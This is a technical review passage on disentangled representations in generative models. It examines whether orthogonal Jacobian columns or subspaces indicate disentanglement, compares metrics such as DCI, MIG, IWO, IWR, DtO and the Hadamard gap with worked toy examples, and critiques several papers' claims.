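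According to the proof, near-orthogonal columns are not sufficient to guarantee that each latent dimension controls a single transformation, although the abstract describes the conditions as both necessary and sufficient. For example, one dimension could both slant and shrink a handwritten digit while another thickened its strokes, and the two changes might still be perpendicular. *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018) reports a similar result for a β-VAE with 32 latent dimensions. Several eigenvectors of $J^{\top}J$ (the Jacobian's right singular vectors) lay close to latent axes, but a visual check showed that changing those dimensions did not reliably change just one factor.

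### Measurements on handwritten digits

Balestriero and colleagues also measured orthogonality in generators trained on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a GAN and a VAE with fully connected generators, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and another GAN and VAE with convolutional generators, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. All four had ten latent dimensions and trained for 300 passes through the data. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 regions from each trained generator and combined the cosines between each region's columns into one number, which is zero when all columns are orthogonal. They repeated the procedure over eight training runs.

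The average was about 0.9 for both fully connected models, and 1.12 and 1.15 for the convolutional ones. The worst of the 10,000 regions scored about 1.3 to 1.4 with fully connected generators and 1.7 to 1.8 with convolutional ones. The averages varied by only about 0.03 between runs, so the difference between architectures is probably real. Training brought the columns closer to orthogonal.

It is less clear how orthogonal a score of 0.9 is, because the paper describes the score in two ways. The main text gives it as the norm $\|Q-I\|_2$, where $Q$ is the matrix of cosines and $I$ the identity matrix, while the table's caption describes a sum of cosines over pairs of different columns. If all 45 pairs overlap equally and the norm is the largest singular value, a score of 0.9 means a cosine of 0.1 for each pair (about 84 degrees). If the score is instead the sum, each cosine is 0.02 (about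 89 degrees). Under either definition, a generator with two nearly redundant dimensions could also score 0.9, with one pair of columns only 26 degrees apart and every other pair perpendicular.

The close match between GANs and VAEs is surprising if the diagonal posterior makes VAEs orthogonal, since a GAN has no posterior. Much of the orthogonality may come from having 784 pixels, in which case neither kind of training contributes much to it.

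The experiment measured only orthogonality, although the caption says that training increases disentanglement. MNIST images are labelled by digit but not by slant, position or stroke thickness, so there were no labels for these factors to compare the latent dimensions with. Balestriero and colleagues checked what the dimensions meant only by eye. They displayed one column from each of the four models as an image and interpreted the images as a rotation to the right, a longer tail on a 5, a rotation to the left and an upward shift. The VAE columns looked smoother than the GAN columns, which they connected with the blurriness of VAE samples. These interpretations are plausible, but they cover only four of the forty columns, each in a single region.

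### Independent mechanisms

A more substantial argument for orthogonality comes from research on causality, which commonly assumes that data are generated by separate mechanisms that share no information with one another. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) summarises this non-statistical kind of independence as "no fine tuning". In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied the principle to the separate influences of latent variables on the data and called the result independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

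The main illustration of IMA is a party where several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. The usual version of the principle assumes that what the guests say is unrelated to the room's acoustics or the placement of the microphones. IMA adds the assumption that the guests did not choose their positions to suit one another. Each guest's influence is the rate at which the recordings change with that guest's voice, and corresponds to one column of the Jacobian.

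The addition matters because the usual version cannot exclude the scrambled solutions that the impossibility theorem relies on. That version compares the distribution of the causes with the function that turns them into data. In unsupervised learning nobody observes the causes, so a learner can choose uniformly distributed latent dimensions. Gresele and colleagues showed that one standard test of the principle accepts any function whose inputs are uniform, including one that mixes the true sources. Comparing the columns with each other avoids this problem because the angles between them do not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

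Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) connects the absence of fine tuning with orthogonality because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Suppose the direction of each source's influence is random, independent of the others and equally likely to point anywhere. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the squared cosines between a fixed direction and $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with a random direction averages $1/n$. A typical cosine therefore has magnitude $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for three pixels and 0.036 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. IMA makes the orthogonality exact by requiring the columns of the Jacobian to be orthogonal at every latent vector.

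This step is the weakest part of the argument when the data are images. Consider a photograph with a million pixels, in which one factor brightens every pixel equally and another is a lamp that lights the left third. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.001. The cosine between brightness and lamp is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, however many pixels the photograph has. The two factors are not orthogonal, even though neither was fine-tuned to match the other. Real factors often affect large connected areas of an image, which can easily overlap.

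Gresele and colleagues write the condition in terms of volumes:

$$\log|\det J|=\sum_i\log\|J_i\|$$

where $J_i$ is column $i$. The left side is the log of the volume that the columns span, and the right side is the log of the volume of a box with the same side lengths. For two columns, these are the areas of a parallelogram and a rectangle. The formula applies when there are as many observed values as latent dimensions. With more pixels than latent dimensions, $\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}$ takes the place of $|\det J|$. In the three-pixel examples, brightness and tilt span an area of 2.45, the same as the rectangle. Brightness and lamp span only 1.41, while a rectangle with their side lengths has an area of 1.73. The right side minus the left side is called the IMA contrast or Hadamard gap, and it is zero only for orthogonal columns.

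Reordering the latent dimensions or stretching each one separately, even by a nonlinear function, does not change this quantity. A measure of disentanglement should have this property, because it should not matter whether a latent dimension records a square's size as its side length or its area. The measure is more sensitive to how pixel values represent light. If an editing program doubles the left pixel's values in the three-pixel generator, the columns for brightness and tilt become (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.55, so the same two factors no longer pass the test.

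### Orthogonality as the definition of a factor

Gresele and colleagues keep the assumption that the sources are statistically independent and add orthogonality to rule out some of the wrong solutions. Simon and colleagues drop independence and define factors by their orthogonal influence. Their example of correlated concepts is hair length and gender, which they say have no well-defined causal link. They argue that users often want to represent factors and their relationships without recovering the true causal structure.

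This position is appealing because the way a portrait changes when the hair gets longer depends on how the picture forms, which stays the same across collections of pictures. A correlation between two factors may appear in one collection and not in another.

The three-pixel generator can show how the two views come apart. Suppose its brightness $a$ and tilt $b$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the brightest pictures come from a room with a window on the left. Two independent noise variables $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ can produce them, with $a=\epsilon_1$ and $b=0.8\epsilon_1+0.6\epsilon_2$. The Jacobian from the noise variables to the image is the product

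$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&0.6\\1&0\\0.2&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns on the right have a cosine of 0.55. If a model's latent dimensions are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, they are independent but their effects overlap. If they are $a$ and $b$, they are correlated but their effects are orthogonal. A penalty on total correlation favours the first model, while requiring orthogonal effects favours the second, which most people would call disentangled.

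Simon and colleagues compare this product to the QR decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a triangular matrix. The triangular matrix holds the correlations, and the other holds the directions of the effects on the image. For an invertible matrix, the split is unique up to signs. They take this as a hint that orthogonality could determine the factors even when the factors are correlated. But the split depends on the order of the columns, so this is only a hint. Reversing the order gives a perpendicular pair that matches neither brightness nor tilt.

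Their full definition has a second condition, which applies to any two generators in the allowed class that differ only by a change of latent coordinates. If the rotation between the two generators' column directions changes when several latent dimensions vary together, some change must also appear when those dimensions vary one at a time. Simon and colleagues argue that a pattern visible only in joint changes would be a mechanism that belongs to no factor. This second condition is harder to accept as part of the ordinary meaning of "factor" than the idea that hair length and head direction change a portrait in separate ways. It concerns derivatives of every order, and nobody can check it by looking at one generator.

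If a factor is defined as something with an orthogonal effect, finding orthogonal columns in a disentangled model is no longer evidence for the definition. The definition is justified only if it picks out the properties that people would name, and simple images are enough to test that.

### Three descriptions of a bar

Suppose a row of eight pixels shows a white bar on a black background, and each pixel's value is the fraction of it that the bar covers. If the left edge is halfway through the third pixel and the right edge is halfway through the sixth, the image is (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). Moving the right edge slightly to the right brightens only the sixth pixel, and moving the left edge slightly to the right darkens only the third. The changes in these two pixels therefore describe the effect of any small change to the bar.

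A generator needs two latent dimensions to specify the bar. These could be the positions of the two edges, the centre and the width, or the left edge and the width. The table shows how each dimension affects the third and sixth pixels while the other stays fixed.

| Latent dimensions | Effect of the first | Effect of the second | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge, right edge | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
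| Centre, width | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Left edge, width | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |

Moving the left edge narrows the bar in the first row, where the right edge stays fixed, but slides the whole bar in the last row, where the width stays fixed and the right edge has to move too. The effect of a latent dimension therefore depends on what the other dimensions hold constant, and it makes no sense to ask whether the left edge is a factor without knowing the rest of the description.

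The first two descriptions satisfy orthogonality, but the third, left edge and width, does not, because its columns are 45 degrees apart. Left edge and width are still a good way to describe a bar. Lines of left-aligned text start at a margin and vary in length, and many drawing programs store a rectangle as the position of one corner and its size. If someone makes a dataset by choosing the left edge and the width independently, these two are the factors under the statistical view. Centre and width are then correlated, since a wider bar with the same left edge has its centre further to the right. For that dataset, left edge and width are therefore disentangled under the statistical view but not under the orthogonality view, and the opposite is true of centre and width.

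Centre and width overlap more than left edge and width do, because changing either the centre or the width moves both edges. They pass the test only because the product of their effects on the third pixel is negative and cancels the product on the sixth. A defender of orthogonality could argue that left edge and width are entangled because changing either one moves the right edge. However, if sharing an edge counts as entanglement, only the first description should pass, and if it doesn't, this objection to the third is much weaker.

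Descriptions that nobody would choose can also pass the test. For the two edges, $J^{\top}J$ is the identity matrix, so the singular values are equal and every pair of perpendicular latent directions has orthogonal effects. In one such pair, the first direction moves the left edge by 2 and the right edge by 1, and the second moves the left edge by −1 and the right edge by 2. The first slides the bar right while narrowing it, and the second widens it a great deal while sliding it slightly right. Their effects on the two pixels are (−2, 1) and (1, 2), which are perpendicular.

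Positions in two dimensions have the same ambiguity. Gresele and colleagues use polar coordinates, a distance $r$ from the centre and an angle $\theta$, as an example that satisfies IMA. These coordinates describe the point $(r\cos\theta,\,r\sin\theta)$, and the inner product of the Jacobian columns, $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and $(-r\sin\theta,\,r\cos\theta)$, is zero everywhere. Horizontal and vertical position are orthogonal too. In polar coordinates, though, the effect of the same latent dimension depends on where the point is. Raising $r$ moves the point to the right when $\theta$ is 0 and upward when $\theta$ is 90 degrees.

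Simon and colleagues discuss this case as a ball on a field and agree that orthogonality alone is not enough to choose between the two descriptions. They prefer horizontal and vertical position because every combination of the two can occur, whereas on a rectangular field the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. This criterion is less helpful for a bar that has to stay inside its row, because neither of the two orthogonal descriptions allows every combination. The left edge cannot pass the right one, and a wide bar cannot have its centre near the end of the row.

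## Disentanglement as orthogonal subspaces

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) call a representation disentangled if the latent space splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to one kind of change in the world and is unaffected by the others. A subspace can have any number of dimensions and any axes. For example, a model can store an object's position in a picture in two latent dimensions, using either horizontal and vertical axes or the same axes turned by 30 degrees. There is no obvious reason to call only one of these disentangled, and the definition allows both. Three-dimensional rotation needs one shared subspace because it does not split into three independent factors. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the reverse order.

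This definition does not require subspaces to be at right angles. The best argument for right angles concerns generalisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what properties an image encoder needs for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. For two-valued concepts and standard training, they proved that the code must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must shift the code in perpendicular directions. In the pretrained encoders they measured, the average cosine similarity between such shifts was about 0.1, against 0.32 in a randomly initialised encoder. However, these encoders do not generate images, and the proof makes the strong assumption that the classifiers give identical probabilities whichever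 permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

### Three ways to store size and shade

In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) compare three two-dimensional latent spaces for circles that vary in size and shade of grey. In the aligned space, each factor has its own axis. In the rotated space, the factors vary along two perpendicular diagonals. In the skewed space, one factor follows an axis, but the other's direction is not perpendicular to it. Geyer and colleagues argue that the rotated space is as useful as the aligned one for most purposes and that the skewed space is worse, yet standard disentanglement scores rank the rotated space last.

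For example, suppose size and shade are independent, each with variance 1, and the skewed code uses the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The angle between them has a cosine of 0.6.

| Code | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | size | shade | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.71 size − 0.71 shade | 0.71 size + 0.71 shade | 0 | 0 |
| Skewed | size + 0.6 shade | 0.8 shade | 0.36 | above 0 |

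The DCI column uses absolute regression coefficients as importances, as *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) does. In the rotated code, predicting either factor takes an absolute weight of 0.71 on both latent dimensions, so each dimension is equally important for both factors and scores 0. In the skewed code, size is $z_1-0.75z_2$ and shade is $1.25z_2$. The first dimension is important only for size and scores 1, the second is important for both factors and scores 0.05, and the weighted average is 0.36. MIG also gives the rotated code 0, because the two dimensions carry equal information about each factor.

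The rotation makes no difference to a linear predictor. If the weights $w$ work for the latent vector $z$, then $Rw$ works for the rotated vector $Rz$, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rz)=w\cdot z$. The two weight vectors also have the same length, so a penalty on that length is the same for both.

The comparison with the skewed code is a little unfair, because the skewed space of Geyer and colleagues also leaves out the largest light circles and the smallest dark ones. A skewed code can include every combination, as the one in the table does, and without noise a linear predictor could recover both factors from it exactly. With noise, the skew makes predictions less precise. The weights for each factor have length 1.25 instead of 1, so noise in the latent vector causes errors 25% larger. With a cosine of 0.95 between the directions, the errors would be about three times as large.

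### How IWO and IWR work

To score a real model, Geyer and colleagues first find the latent directions that matter for each factor. For each labelled factor, their procedure, generative component analysis (GCA), passes the latent vector through a chain of linear layers, each of which removes one dimension, until only one is left. At every step, a separate neural network predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. The layers and networks train together, so each layer learns to drop the direction that contributes least to the prediction.

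Let $\mathcal L_l$ be the prediction error with $l$ dimensions left, $\mathcal L_0$ the error from always guessing the average, and $R$ the smallest number of dimensions that reaches the lowest error. The importance of direction $l$ is its share of the total improvement:

$$\alpha_l=\frac{\mathcal L_{l-1}-\mathcal L_l}{\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L_R}$$

The direction itself, $b_l$, is the one that the corresponding layer removes, at right angles to all those removed earlier. Importance-Weighted Orthogonality (IWO) then compares the directions for two factors $j$ and $k$:

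$$\mathrm{IWO}(j,k)=1-\sum_{l,m}\sqrt{\alpha_l^{(j)}\alpha_m^{(k)}}\,\big(b_l^{(j)}\cdot b_m^{(k)}\big)^2$$

It is 1 if the two subspaces are perpendicular, and 0 if both factors use the same directions with the same importance. In the circle example, it is 1 for the aligned and rotated codes and $1-0.6^2=0.64$ for the skewed one. Importance-Weighted Rank (IWR) measures how concentrated a single factor is among $L$ latent dimensions:

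$$\mathrm{IWR}(j)=1+\sum_l\alpha_l^{(j)}\log_L\alpha_l^{(j)}$$

A factor that needs only one direction scores 1, and one that is spread evenly over the whole latent space scores 0.

Suppose a model has four latent dimensions, and the factors are orientation and size. Guessing the average gives an error of 1 for both. For orientation, the error is 0.2 with one dimension and 0 with two, so the importances are 0.8 and 0.2. Size needs only one dimension. Let orientation use (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), in that order of importance, and let size use (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Size overlaps only with the minor orientation direction, and IWO is $1-\sqrt{0.2}\times0.36\approx0.84$. The same overlap with the main direction would give $1-\sqrt{0.8}\times0.36\approx0.68$. IWR is 0.64 for orientation and 1 for size. (An appendix to the paper offers a matrix shortcut that leaves out the square root. It gives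 0.93 instead of 0.84 here, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.)

Rotating the latent space turns all these directions together, so neither IWO nor IWR changes. Geyer and colleagues confirmed this on artificial codes with ten latent dimensions and five factors, where each factor depended on its own two dimensions. A random rotation cut DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21, while IWO stayed at 0.98 and IWR at 0.69. In a harder case, each factor depended on five dimensions, and any two factors shared two dimensions on average. The correct IWO for this case is 0.6, and GCA gave 0.61.

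GCA needs the true factor values for many images, so IWO can be computed only for labelled collections. IWO also does not use the generator, and its angles can differ from those in image space. The brightness and lamp generator has an IWO of 1 because each factor has its own latent axis, but the factors' effects on the image are 55 degrees apart. Conversely, if the bar's labelled factors are left edge and width, a model whose latent dimensions are centre and width has perpendicular effects on the image but an IWO of only 0.8. *Orthogonal* has another meaning in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), where the training loss makes the values of different latent dimensions orthogonal across a batch of examples. If those values average zero, this means only that they are uncorrelated.

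### Correlations with performance

Geyer and colleagues tested whether their scores pick out useful representations. They used six kinds of VAE, six regularisation strengths and ten random seeds on each of six datasets, for 2,160 models in total. The datasets were dSprites, two variants of it with random colours or a painting in the background, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (rendered cars) and smallNORB (photographs of toys). The task was to predict the factors from the latent vector, using a random forest, logistic regression or a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). For each kind of VAE on each dataset, they averaged over seeds and correlated every score with performance across the regularisation strengths. Averaged over all datasets and kinds of VAE, their correlations come to:

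| Predictor | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The abstract's claim that IWO and IWR are consistently better than the traditional scores is too strong. A random forest splits the data on one latent dimension at a time, so it benefits from axis alignment. With random forests, DCI disentanglement had an average correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for IWO, excluding Cars3D, where the DCI correlation was negative. IWO has a large advantage for the other two predictors, but each underlying correlation rests on only six points, one per regularisation strength, and some were negative. With the multilayer perceptron, IWO's average correlation for β-TCVAE was −0.28.

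A more serious problem with reading these results as evidence for orthogonality is that IWO partly measures how well a neural network can predict the factors, which is nearly the same as the task. When the networks in GCA cannot predict a factor fully, the procedure spreads the leftover error evenly over the importances of all the latent dimensions. Suppose two factors lie on perpendicular axes in a ten-dimensional latent space, and the networks remove only half of the error for each. The main importance is then 0.55 and the other nine are 0.05, and IWO falls from 1 to 0.27 although no angle has changed. A version based on the angles alone did much worse, averaging 0.35 with logistic regression and 0.21 with random forests. That version also counts trivial directions as much as important ones, so the angles may still matter, but the experiment supports the combined score more than orthogonality.

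Another, less circular test required a network to outline the sprite in dSprites images with a painting in the background. The average correlation was 0.38 for IWO and 0.58 for IWR, and close to zero for DCI disentanglement and MIG. For IWO, the correlation ranged from −0.65 to 1.00 across kinds of VAE, so this one dataset is weak evidence.

### Building orthogonal subspaces into an autoencoder

Other researchers impose orthogonality on the latent space from the start. *Product of Orthogonal Spheres Parameterization for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) applies orthogonality constraints to blocks of the latent vector. In *Orthogonality-Enforced Latent Space in Autoencoders*, Cha and Thiyagalingam (2023) build orthogonality into the architecture of an autoencoder that has no prior and is trained only to reconstruct its input.

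An earlier version, *Disentangling Autoencoders (DAE)* (2022), describes the layers. The model rescales the encoder's outputs to a common range, then multiplies them by factors estimated with PCA to account for some properties having more possible values than others. During training, another layer adds Gaussian noise so that nearby codes decode to similar images. The last step before the decoder replaces each latent dimension $z_j$ with the pair $(\cos2\pi z_j,\ \sin2\pi z_j)$. Varying one dimension therefore traces a circle in its own plane, and the planes are perpendicular by construction.

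On toy images that varied only in position, this model scored 0.99 on DCI disentanglement, barely ahead of the best VAE variant at 0.97. When colour and shape also varied, it scored 0.95, while the best of seven VAE-type models scored 0.62. The perpendicular planes alone cannot explain this large gap, because they would be just as perpendicular if the encoder mapped a mixture of position and colour to each one. The scaling and the noise presumably account for much of it.

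*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) uses a model with orthogonal subspaces and also acknowledges that its theory does not imply that the subspaces match the factors. In its experiments, the subspaces represented frequency bands and became specific to a factor only to the extent that the factors lay in different bands.

### Does axis alignment matter?

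One objection to a rotated code is that its dimensions can't be interpreted individually. To make a circle larger without changing its shade, a user would have to change both dimensions together.

Geyer and colleagues reply that even an aligned code is of little use without at least partial access to the factors, and that this access is also enough to undo a rotation. For the circles, size is $0.71z_1+0.71z_2$. With ten latent dimensions, a linear map for one factor has eleven numbers to estimate, so fitting it should not need many labels.

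Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained VAEs on images with correlated factors. In one model, two latent dimensions each mixed object size and viewing angle. They found that a small number of labels, applied after training, could realign such dimensions.

Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, looked for factor directions that need not be axes. They held one factor fixed, varied the others, and used PCA to find the latent direction with the least variance. They repeated this for many values of the factor and combined the results into one direction. On 3D Shapes, an autoencoder called AVAE had a MIG of 0.08 along its axes and 0.67 along the new directions, which were almost perpendicular. For β-TCVAE, MIG rose only from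 0.40 to 0.46. AVAE matches the overall distribution of latent vectors to the prior and has a deterministic encoder, so it lacks the diagonal posterior that favours the axes in a VAE. Rotated codes like the one in the circle example therefore occur in practice, and axis-based scores can badly underestimate their disentanglement.

However, a linear map can straighten a skewed code as well as a rotated one, so this reply weakens the case for requiring axis alignment without supporting a requirement of orthogonality. It also helps only with labelled factors. Someone may be able to name an aligned dimension after looking at one traversal, but undoing a rotation requires measured values of the factor across a set of images. These are easy to get for dSprites, but many factors in photographs have no labels, so nobody knows which rotation to undo unless useful directions are found by other means,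 as in some searches of trained GANs. Otherwise, axis alignment has to come from training.

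## What an orthogonality score measures and what chance would give

Measuring the angles between the columns of a generator's Jacobian doesn't require the labels that MIG and IWO need. But near-orthogonal columns don't by themselves show axis alignment, where each latent dimension holds one factor, because the columns can be close to orthogonal for other reasons. The meaning of a low score depends on how it was calculated and on what score an arbitrary generator would get.

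### Four ways to score the columns

The simplest measure is the matrix $Q$ of cosines between the columns. If the columns are orthogonal, every off-diagonal entry is zero. Stretching a latent dimension doesn't change $Q$, because the cosine divides by the lengths. Reordering the dimensions rearranges the entries, and reversing one flips some signs. Researchers usually reduce the matrix to one number, but an average over the 45 pairs among ten columns can obscure one nearly parallel pair, and in a signed sum, cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

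Rolínek and colleagues start from the SVD instead. Since distinct singular values make the columns orthogonal exactly when $V$ only reorders or flips the latent axes, they measure how far $V$ is from doing that. Their distance to orthogonality (DtO) is

$$\mathrm{DtO}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|V_i-P(V_i)\|_F$$

Here $V_i$ comes from the Jacobian at the encoder's mean for image $i$, and $P(V_i)$ is the nearest signed permutation matrix, which has a single 1 or −1 in each row and column. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Reordering the columns of $V_i$ or flipping their signs doesn't affect the score because $P(V_i)$ changes in the same way. With two latent dimensions, $V$ is at most 45 degrees away from a signed permutation. If the angle is $\theta$, DtO is $2\sqrt2\sin(\theta/2)$, which ranges from 0 to 1.08. The range widens with more dimensions,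 so DtO values are comparable only between models with the same number of latent dimensions.

The Hadamard gap compares the volume that the columns span with the volume of a box with the same side lengths. For two columns it depends only on their cosine, as Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, derive:

$$\log\|J_i\|+\log\|J_j\|-\log|J_{\{i,j\}}|=-\tfrac12\log(1-\cos^2\theta_{ij})$$

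where $|J_{\{i,j\}}|$ is the area the two columns span and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them. This formula penalises nearly parallel columns heavily. Suppose one generator has a cosine of 0.3 at every latent vector, and another has a cosine of 0 at 95% of them and 0.99 at the rest. The average cosine favours the second generator (0.05 against 0.3), but the average gap favours the first (0.05 against 0.10).

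With three or more columns, the gap also detects redundancy that pairwise comparisons miss. Three columns that lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise cosines of −0.5 and pairwise gaps of only 0.14, but together they span no volume, so their joint gap is infinite. Adding columns never reduces the gap. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) therefore divide it by the number of columns, but they warn that even these values are strictly comparable only when the number of columns is the same.

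Galperin and Köthe's 2025 paper also keeps the column lengths, which the cosines and the gap discard. For a generator with a standard Gaussian latent vector, the manifold entropy of dimension $i$ is

$$H_i=\tfrac12(1+\log2\pi)+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\|J_i(z)\|\big]$$

The manifold entropy $H_i$ of a latent dimension measures how widely the images spread when only that dimension varies. The entropy of the generated images is the sum of the $H_i$ minus the average Hadamard gap. A manifold entropy has no perfect value. Its main use is to rank dimensions by their effect on the image, so that researchers can drop those with almost no effect before looking at angles. A dimension that a VAE leaves unused has a Jacobian column close to zero, whose direction is mostly numerical noise.

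| Measure | Value for orthogonal columns | Depends on column lengths | Work beyond the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column cosines | 0 | no | inner products |
| DtO | 0 if the singular values are distinct | yes | an SVD and a search for the nearest signed permutation |
| Hadamard gap | 0 | no | a determinant |
| Manifold entropies | any | yes | logs of the lengths |

Scoring a finished model is feasible, and computing the Jacobian takes most of the time. Software can compute each column in one differentiation pass through the generator, so the number of passes grows with the number of latent dimensions. Galperin and Köthe timed this on BigGAN, a GAN with 128 latent dimensions that generates 256-by-256-pixel colour images. Jacobians at 64 latent vectors took about two minutes on one graphics card, and the gaps for all pairs of dimensions took another 7 to 8 seconds.

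Using the gap during training is harder because it has to be computed at every step. In their later work, Galperin and Köthe estimate it from one randomly chosen column per image, which makes each training step of their main model take about 2.5 times as long. They train normalizing flows, which are invertible generators with as many latent dimensions as pixel values. Unlike GANs and ordinary VAEs, flows already compute the volume term during training.

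### Mixing brightness and tilt

The three-pixel generator shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose two new latent dimensions replace brightness and tilt. The first raises both together, and the second raises brightness while lowering tilt. Dividing both by $\sqrt2$ makes this a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, combined with a reflection. The new Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.41&0\\0.71&0.71\\0&1.41\end{pmatrix}$$

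The first dimension now mostly lights the left pixel and the second mostly lights the right one. Each is an equal mixture of brightness and tilt, so the original factors are as entangled as a rotation can make them. Yet the columns have an inner product of only 0.5 and a squared length of 2.5 each, so the cosine between them is 0.2 and the angle is 78 degrees. The Hadamard gap is 0.02, but DtO is 1.08, its worst possible value in two dimensions.

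The manifold entropies are 1.97 for brightness and 1.77 for tilt, and the rotation makes both 1.88. Their sum rises from 3.73 to 3.75, but subtracting the gap of 0.02 gives 3.73 again, because the rotated generator produces the same images with the same probabilities.

The cosine is small because brightness and tilt have columns of similar length. In general, let two orthogonal columns have lengths $a$ and $b$, with $a\ge b$, and unit directions $u$ and $w$. After the same mixing, the columns are

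$$\frac{au+bw}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{au-bw}{\sqrt2}$$

Since $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the inner product is $(a^2-b^2)/2$. Both squared lengths are $(a^2+b^2)/2$, so

$$\cos\theta=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

For brightness and tilt this is $(3-2)/(3+2)=0.2$. Rotations of this generator by other angles give smaller cosines, so their directions are closer to orthogonal.

| Ratio of lengths $a/b$ | Cosine after mixing | Hadamard gap | DtO |
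|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1.22 (brightness and tilt) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

A low cosine can therefore mean that the latent axes match the factors, or just that the factors change the image by similar amounts. The cosine and the gap can't distinguish these cases, so anyone who reports them should also report the column lengths.

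### Columns of equal length

When $a=b$, as for the two edges of the bar, the columns stay orthogonal under every rotation, so a cosine of 0 between them gives no information about the choice of axes. DtO is also ill-defined in this case, because the SVD can return any rotation as $V$. The same generator could score 0 or 1.08 depending on which rotation the software returns.

DtO is also unreliable when the columns have almost equal lengths. Two columns with lengths 1.005 and 1 that meet at 89.4 degrees are nearly orthogonal, but their DtO is 0.79. If a generator's factors have similar strengths, a high DtO may therefore reflect a tiny overlap rather than a real mixture.

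Very unequal column lengths have the opposite effect. Making the second column of the mixed three-pixel generator ten times as long leaves the cosine at 0.2 but lowers DtO from 1.08 to 0.03. The longest column dominates the SVD, so the first singular direction lies almost along its axis.

As a result, the scores can rank two generators in opposite orders. Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a small decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The cosine is −0.33, so these columns are further from orthogonal than those of the mixed three-pixel generator, but their DtO is only 0.12. One column is about four times as long as the other, so mixing is easy to detect. After a 45-degree rotation, the cosine is 0.90 and DtO is 0.97.

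Equal lengths also occur in real data, because random noise has the same strength in every direction. Galperin and Köthe fitted PCA several times to small CelebA images (2,352 pixel values each), adding independent Gaussian noise for each fit. PCA always returns orthogonal directions, but only about 653 of them matched between two fits, close to the 657 components with more variance than the noise. Noise dominates the remaining components and makes their lengths nearly equal, so each fit returned a different rotation of them. Averaging over 500 noise samples per image instead of 10 raised the number of matching directions to 1,252, because smaller differences in length became detectable.

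### What random columns would score

Even columns with no relation to any factor are nearly orthogonal if there are enough pixels. Two random directions in the pixel space of MNIST typically have a cosine of 0.036, which is an angle of 88 degrees. An angle close to 90 degrees is therefore weak evidence that training made the columns orthogonal.

A generator with a random Jacobian can look almost perfectly orthogonal by its cosines but poorly aligned by DtO. If every entry of the Jacobian is an independent Gaussian number, rotating the latent space does not change the Jacobian's distribution, so $V$ is a uniformly random rotation however many pixels there are. With two latent dimensions, the average DtO is then 0.55.

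Balestriero and colleagues found a score of about 0.9 for generators of handwritten digits with ten latent dimensions. It is unclear which definition of the score applies, so comparing it with random vectors cannot show whether these generators are more orthogonal than chance. If the score is the norm of $Q-I$, it corresponds to cosines near 0.1. Ten random columns would score only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the trained generators would be much less orthogonal than chance. If the score is the sum of the absolute cosines over the 45 pairs, random columns would score about 1.3, and the trained generators would be slightly more orthogonal than chance.

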